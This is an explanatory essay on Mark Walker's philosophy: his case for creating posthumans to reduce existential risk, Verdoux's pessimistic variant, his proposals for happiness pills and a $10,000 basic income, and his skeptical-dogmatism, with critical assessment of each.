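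The critic also asks whether posthumans would lead human civilisation through its troubles or simply replace it. First Things raised the same worry sarcastically, writing that the only way to save humanity is apparently "to get rid of it ourselves". Walker has a good answer if we or our grandchildren become the posthumans, since nobody would have to die or make way for anyone else. His answer is weaker if posthumans are a separate group who live alongside ordinary people and outcompete them.

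Posthumans would count as intelligent life from Earth, so the term "existential risk" does not cover a future in which they kill every human being and then flourish. That makes the outcome easy to miss, but anyone who cares about human beings in particular should count it as a failure and include it in r.

We might also fail to recognise posthuman virtue. The critic's cat doesn't understand that feeding her less than she would like is a favour, and we might understand posthuman kindness no better. The cat benefits anyway, but she didn't have to decide whether to create her owner, whereas we would need to judge the characters of early posthumans in time to stop if something was going wrong. Walker's earlier work makes this problem harder for him, because he argued against Donald Davidson that a superior being might have thoughts we could never translate into our language. Some of those thoughts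 could be about right and wrong. Going slowly would help, because parents could still understand a child who was only somewhat more truthful and caring than they are.

The critic also doubts that we have nearly reached the limit of our capacity for evil. Neuroscience may make new kinds of pain and degradation possible, and some transhumanists want to remake nature as well as humanity. If extinction were the only harm that mattered, Walker could reply that nothing is worse than everyone dying. A consequentialist can't say this so easily, because a long future full of suffering might be worse than no future at all. So the policy most likely to prevent extinction need not be the best one.

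Artificial intelligence does not appear in the passages of the essay that Verdoux and First Things quote. Walker sees the danger in genetic engineering and defines transhumanism as a way of improving human biology. The sceptical commenter on The New Atlantis blog argued that he had overlooked intelligent machines, which would improve long before anyone could engineer a significantly more intelligent human and which we could use to extend our own intelligence. The commenter has been right about the order so far. Such machines might do some of the work Walker wanted posthumans to do, which would make posthumans less necessary, but the machines could also be dangerous.

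### The pessimist's version

Verdoux agrees with Walker that creating posthumans is the safest course, but is much less hopeful. Most transhumanists believe in progress, but Verdoux points to evidence that people's health declined when they took up farming and did not recover for most of the time since. On this view, much of what technology does is solve problems that earlier technology created.

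Verdoux also thinks the danger is growing quickly. Before 1945 there were one or two kinds of existential risk, chiefly asteroids and comets, while a list Bostrom published in 2002 has 23. Counting risks is a poor way to measure danger, which depends far more on their probabilities. The total also varies with how finely one divides the risks, and four of Bostrom's categories are for "something unforeseen".

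Verdoux accepts that transhumanism would make us more likely to destroy ourselves, but supports it because the alternatives would be worse. Verdoux calls this position rational capitulationism, with transhumanism as "the safest unsafe passage into the future". Verdoux also takes the argument against steady-as-she-goes a little further than Walker does, arguing that a ban on person-engineering might drive it underground and that the people who secretly enhanced themselves might become superior to everyone else.

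Unlike Walker in the quoted passages, Verdoux considers anarcho-primitivism, the view that we should abandon industrial technology and live as hunter-gatherers. Verdoux rejects it as morally repugnant because hunting and gathering could not feed the present population, so the change would cause enormous suffering. That is an excellent reason, but it has nothing to do with extinction. A world of hunter-gatherers would have no engineered diseases or nuclear weapons to fear, and a one-kilometre asteroid strikes only about once in half a million years. If all that mattered were the risk of destroying ourselves, primitivism might well be the safest choice. Since Verdoux rejects primitivism for its effect on people's welfare, he should judge transhumanism by the same standard.

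Philippe Verdoux is the same person as Émile P. Torres, who formerly published as Phil Torres. In *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres (2009) summarises the argument, citing it as "my recent paper", and calls the endorsement of transhumanism tentative. The endorsement did not last. Interviewed by Sirius (2023) in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalls starting out as a critic and then becoming "a sort of transhumanist", mainly because the technology seemed inevitable and it seemed better to join in and guide it.

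Torres later left the movement and became a vocal critic, according to the biographical article *Émile P. Torres*. Torres (2025), in *Call for Abstracts*, asked philosophers for papers on "pro-extinctionism", the view that artificial general intelligence or some other posthuman should replace our species. First Things accused Walker of something similar in 2009, although Walker presents posthumans as a way to avoid extinction.

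In 2009 Torres shared Walker's premise that people won't give up a whole field of technology, calling the idea that they would "entirely implausible". According to the same biographical article, Torres has since argued for a moratorium on developing AI, and so presumably thinks that one could work. This change of mind doesn't refute Walker's argument, but if people can stop one dangerous technology, Walker needs a better reason than Prohibition to think that they can't stop another.

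## What do Walker's three main books argue?

Walker's case for posthumans concerns technology that does not exist yet, but most of what he recommends in his three main books could begin much sooner.

### Pills for people who are already well

In *Happy-People-Pills For All*, Walker (2013) argues for drugs that would make people happier even if they aren't depressed. He had already worked out the core of the argument in *Happy-people-pills for all* (Walker, 2011), where he defines happiness as positive moods and emotions such as joy, interest and contentment. He cites twin studies that put its heritability at 50 to 80 per cent, and finds it curious that researchers who want to make people happier have so few biological approaches to offer.

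The drugs would mimic the temperament of people Walker calls hyperthymic, roughly the happiest 5 or 10 per cent. His example comes from the psychiatrist Richard Friedman. A woman who had lost her husband and her job within a year came to Friedman for advice about her grieving son. She was sad but still upbeat, slept five or six hours a night, and said she had always been "happy for no good reason". Researchers would find such people with questionnaires, compare their genes and brain chemistry with other people's, and try to develop a pill that reproduces the differences.

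Walker thinks this would cost at most $10 billion over ten years. He takes the figure from an estimate of the cost of conquering Alzheimer's disease, because he thinks the two problems are about equally hard. The figure now looks optimistic, because by the mid-2020s the US government had spent well over $10 billion on Alzheimer's research without finding a cure.

A cheaper plan is to test existing antidepressants on healthy people, for $100 million at most. Walker cites a review that found 135 studies of healthy volunteers, most of them designed to look for side effects. Only one lasted six weeks, the usual length of a trial for depression. The reviewers thought the drugs seemed to lift healthy people's moods, increasingly over time. But some volunteers felt so ill that they dropped out, and Walker acknowledges that we don't know whether the drugs would work.

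The most common objection comes from *Brave New World*, whose contented citizens take a drug called soma. Many readers of the novel conclude that we must choose between happiness and achievement. Walker replies that soma sedates people in larger doses, but the pills he proposes would not. He also argues that happiness causes achievement.

For this he relies on Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener, who reviewed 225 papers. Some studies compare happy and unhappy people at one moment, and others follow people over time to see whether those who start out happier achieve more later. In laboratory experiments, researchers lift people's moods and measure how they perform. Happier people tend to have better jobs, more friends and better health. If happiness causes these things, the pills should appeal to people who value only happiness, to perfectionists, who value the development of human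 excellence, and to pluralists, who value both.

The correlation between happiness and success at work is 0.27. Suppose a pill moved someone from the middle of the population to the 95th percentile for happiness. If the whole correlation came from happiness causing success, that person would rise to about the 67th percentile for success at work. If only half of the correlation did, they would reach about the 59th.

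Walker makes a big assumption in a footnote, that no third factor produces both happiness and success. Friedman's visitor, for example, was full of energy and needed little sleep. That would help anyone's career, and a drug that copied her mood might not copy her energy. Some of the gains would also disappear if everyone took the pills. Cheerfulness may help one candidate get a job, but making every candidate more cheerful doesn't create more jobs. The effects on health and friendship don't have this problem, so they are the stronger part of Walker's case.

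### Would the happiness be real, and would it be appropriate?

Probably the strongest objection came from the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, in a report published ten years before Walker's book. The Council argued that some things ought to make us sad or ashamed, and wrote that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being".

Walker answers that hyperthymic people still feel distress. The woman in Friedman's office mourned her husband and worried about her son, and a study of college students found that the happiest still had bad moods. This is a good reply to the idea that the pills would make people laugh at funerals. It is less clear that people on the pills would feel as much as an event deserves. Walker asks how much sorrow a death deserves, and thinks most of us would admire the widow's resilience. He is probably right about private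 grief. Injustice is a harder case because distress often moves people to act against it, although Walker cites evidence that happy people aren't necessarily satisfied with politics.

The Council also worried that happiness from a pill would not really be one's own. Walker replies that this confuses the artificial with the inauthentic. He imagines Suzie, who is naturally hyperthymic but wants to feel gloomier because she thinks it would make her a better artist. Her happiness is natural, but it isn't authentic because it doesn't reflect her values. Happiness from a pill could be both artificial and authentic if it helped someone be the person they wanted to be. But the drug might change what people want. Someone who dreaded becoming relentlessly cheerful might be delighted with it a month later, and we can't use Walker's test to decide which opinion should count.

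Walker concludes that governments should fund the research, since $1 billion a year was about 0.05 per cent of US health care spending at the time. For readers who want governments to do less, he argues that a ban would at least be unjust, as it would be to ban psychologists from coaching healthy people to be happier. But the pills might cause nausea or insomnia, which coaching rarely does. Walker says that the pills would by definition mimic the biology of naturally happy people, but this assumes that the chemists succeed.

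Walker restated the moral argument in "Utilitarianism and Happy People Pills" (2023). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, taking such drugs will improve our lives and we have a moral duty to improve our lives, so we should make the drugs and take them. Utilitarians can accept that duty because they count my happiness equally with everyone else's. For the same reason, if my money would do more good for someone poorer, I should spend it on them first. The duty also seems to apply to Suzie and to everyone else who would rather keep the moods they have. In 2011 Walker conceded that for some people authentic happiness means living with what their genes gave them.

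*Choice*, an American magazine that reviews books for academic libraries, recommended Walker's book to general readers "with reservations".

### Ten thousand dollars a year

In *Free Money for All* (2016), Walker proposes that the United States pay every adult citizen $10,000 a year in monthly instalments, whether or not they work. There are roughly 240 million adult citizens, so the gross cost would be about $2.4 trillion a year, more than twice what the country spends on its armed forces.

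Walker would pay for this with a new value added tax (VAT), cuts in military spending, and savings from replacing the present health system with universal tax-funded care, according to a review of *Free Money for All* by the Citizen's Income Trust, a British organisation that promotes debate about basic income. The net cost would be much lower than the gross cost because people would pay some of the money back. With an illustrative VAT of 10 per cent, someone who spent $40,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $4,000 and be left $6,000 better off, while someone who spent $100,000 would break even.

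It would still be hard to raise enough. American consumers spend something like $20 trillion a year, so a 10 per cent VAT with no exemptions would bring in about $2 trillion, and actual VATs exempt many purchases. Savings on health care would also help less than they seem to. Tax-funded care might well be cheaper for the country as a whole, but most of the savings would go to employers and households, while the government would take on bills that they now pay. The government could spend those savings on a basic income only by raising other taxes to collect them.

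Walker defends the policy because of its good consequences, not because people have a right to it. He also describes the payment as a dividend on assets that citizens own together, such as infrastructure and federal land. This neatly answers the free-rider objection, that people who could work would live on the payment instead, since nobody expects shareholders to work for their dividends. But shareholders receive only what the company can afford to pay them, and most of the money for Walker's payment would come from a tax on spending, not from public land. Richard Caputo, a professor of social policy who assessed the book proposal for the publisher, found the chapter defending basic income to believers in capitalist rights somewhat convoluted compared with the rest.

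Walker claims that a basic income would make Americans happier. This is mostly compatible with his work on pills, where he quotes researchers who found that an identical twin's happiness predicts a person's own far better than income does. A trait's heritability is a poor guide to what would happen if conditions changed for everyone. Height is also highly heritable, but better food has made whole populations taller. The heritability of happiness is therefore a weaker argument for concentrating on biology than Walker suggests in the article on pills.

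The argument from freedom is that people with a guaranteed income could choose their own course in life, including working less. Citizen's Income Trust makes the best objection to this argument. Many poor Americans lose benefits as they earn more. If someone loses 60 cents in benefits for every extra dollar, working longer hardly seems worth it. A basic income doesn't shrink as people earn more, so to the extent it replaced those benefits, it would give them a reason to work more. The reviewer concludes that the effect on working hours is less predictable than Walker thinks. This weakens his prediction more than his argument from freedom, because people who choose to work longer once it pays are also freer than they were.

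### Robots, horses and peace

Walker expects robots to put many people out of work. Economists often reply that new technology has always created new jobs. Walker answers that if this were a reliable rule, "surely capitalism should have found jobs for horses" after the invention of the internal combustion engine.

The comparison is better than it first sounds. Horses could still pull things in 1950, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. People have so far done better because they could move to jobs that required thinking, but this advantage shrinks as machines learn to think. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the proposal. A single person needs over $15,000 a year to reach the official US poverty line, so $10,000 would be a useful supplement to a low wage but a poor substitute for one.

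Walker also argues that a basic income would make the world more peaceful, because people made destitute by technology might use it for terrorism or war. The same worry about small groups with dangerous tools led him to favour creating posthumans. A basic income might reduce the number of such people, but it would not help a destitute biologist abroad, who would be just as dangerous, because only American citizens would receive it.

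If the robots could have feelings, we would also have to ask how to treat them. In a 2006 paper, "Mary Poppins 3000s of the World Unite", Walker asked whether it is wrong to build machines that enjoy serving us. His later account of authentic happiness makes the question harder. By that account, a robot nanny that loved its work, and whose values all favoured serving, would be authentically happy, even though its manufacturer had chosen both the happiness and the values. Anyone who still thinks building it would be wrong needs an objection that doesn't depend on how the robot feels about its life.

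### Disbelieving one's own views

In *Outlines of Skeptical-Dogmatism*, Walker (2023) asks how much confidence we should have in arguments like these. The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics suspended judgement about philosophical theories, while their opponents, the Dogmatists, believed the theories they preferred. Walker instead recommends disbelief. In politics, for example, he thinks we should disbelieve libertarianism, conservatism, socialism, liberalism and every alternative to them.

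This is less strange than it sounds, because Walker uses "disbelieve" for thinking that a view is more likely false than true. Suppose there are four rival views and exactly one is true. Someone who disbelieves all four is right about three of them. Someone who believes one and rejects the rest is right about all four if they picked the true view. If they picked a false one, they are wrong about that view and about the true one, so they are right about only two. If p is the chance that they picked the true view, the number they can expect to get right is

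4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

which is more than three only if p is greater than 50 per cent. The threshold is the same for any larger number of rivals.

Dogmatists can accept all of this, since they think their own view is more than 50 per cent likely. Walker therefore needs evidence that they are usually wrong to think so, and he points to how much philosophers disagree. *Na-na, na-na, boo-boo* (Walker 2022) uses a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers. On 17 of its 30 questions, no answer had a majority. In ethics, about 26 per cent of philosophers favoured deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), 24 per cent consequentialism and 18 per cent virtue ethics. Even if the most popular of these is true, only 26 of the 68 who picked one of the three, or 38 per cent, are right. If philosophers gain a point for each theory they judge correctly and lose one for each they misjudge, those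 68 average 0.53 points. They would score one point each if they disbelieved all three, and nothing if they suspended judgement.

The result depends on how bad a mistake is compared with how good a correct answer is. If a mistake were more than twice as bad as a correct answer is good, suspending judgement would be best in this three-way dispute. With four rivals, it would have to be more than three times as bad. Walker also considers whether the rival theories might be the same theory in different words. If they were all true, someone who disbelieved them would be wrong about every one. He thinks this is unlikely to be common because philosophical theories tend to multiply. He describes a conference-goer who wants to drink with fellow consequentialists but ends up alone, because they disagree about what is good, and those who agree about that disagree about what pleasure is.

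Walker concedes that his argument gives philosophers who think they are better than average at finding the truth no reason to change their minds. He concedes too much, because being above average isn't enough to entitle someone to a belief. A philosopher with a 45 per cent chance of being right about ethics would be well above the average of 38 per cent, but would still do better to disbelieve all three theories.

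Walker makes a stronger version of the point in another 2022 paper. He argues that if we may believe our preferred views in such disputes, we may also believe that we are "über epistemic superiors" to the colleagues who disagree. Presumably this is because if I give my own view more than a 50 per cent chance of being right, I must give all the rival views together less than 50 per cent. Few philosophers would say this about themselves. They might reply that they are judging the arguments rather than the people, and that a poll is poor evidence about which argument is sound.

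### Should Walker believe it?

The obvious objection is that skeptical-dogmatism is itself a controversial philosophical view, so if it is true, we should apparently disbelieve it. Walker discusses this in the book's fifth chapter, *Skeptical-Dogmatism and the Self-Undermining Objection*, and points out that other forms of scepticism have long faced the same charge. Elsewhere he says, presumably joking, that he has put a similar charge against conciliationism "to rest for all of eternity". Conciliationism is the view that we should become less confident when our intellectual equals disagree with us. *Meta-Philosophical Skepticism* (2025) still treats self-defeat as a straightforward objection to scepticism about philosophy.

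The objection is weaker than it looks, because a theory can be true even if nobody has good enough reason to believe it. Walker is still in the odd position of arguing for something he should think is probably wrong. He could avoid much of this problem by defending a narrower claim. Someone who accepts the arithmetic and the survey could disbelieve each of the main theories of ethics without holding any general theory about philosophy.

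The *International Journal for the Study of Skepticism* published a symposium on the book in 2025, with papers by Mark Satta, Roger Clarke and Brian Ribeiro. Not all the contributors were hostile to scepticism, since Walker had earlier named Ribeiro as one of the few philosophers who take scepticism about philosophy seriously. Walker begins his replies by clarifying how confidence relates to belief and to credence, the degree of probability someone gives a claim. The distinction between belief and credence matters a lot for his view. Someone who gives one theory 40 per cent and three rivals 20 per cent each disbelieves all four in Walker's sense, but still has a clear favourite.

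Having a favourite also helps in deciding how to act. Walker sketches in the book how a skeptical-dogmatist might live, and thinks we should strive to live that way. Acting on a view doesn't require believing it. To discuss whether false optimism can be justified, Walker uses the example of a baseball player who gets a hit a third of the time. The player should disbelieve that he will hit the next ball, but he should still swing.

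A skeptical-dogmatist can also look for policies that several rival theories recommend. Walker's 2011 argument for happy-people-pills is a good example, because he aimed it at people who value happiness, excellence or both. The 2023 version is harder to accept on this basis if, as its title suggests, it depends on utilitarianism. But Walker says there that he isn't trying to get the reader to believe it.
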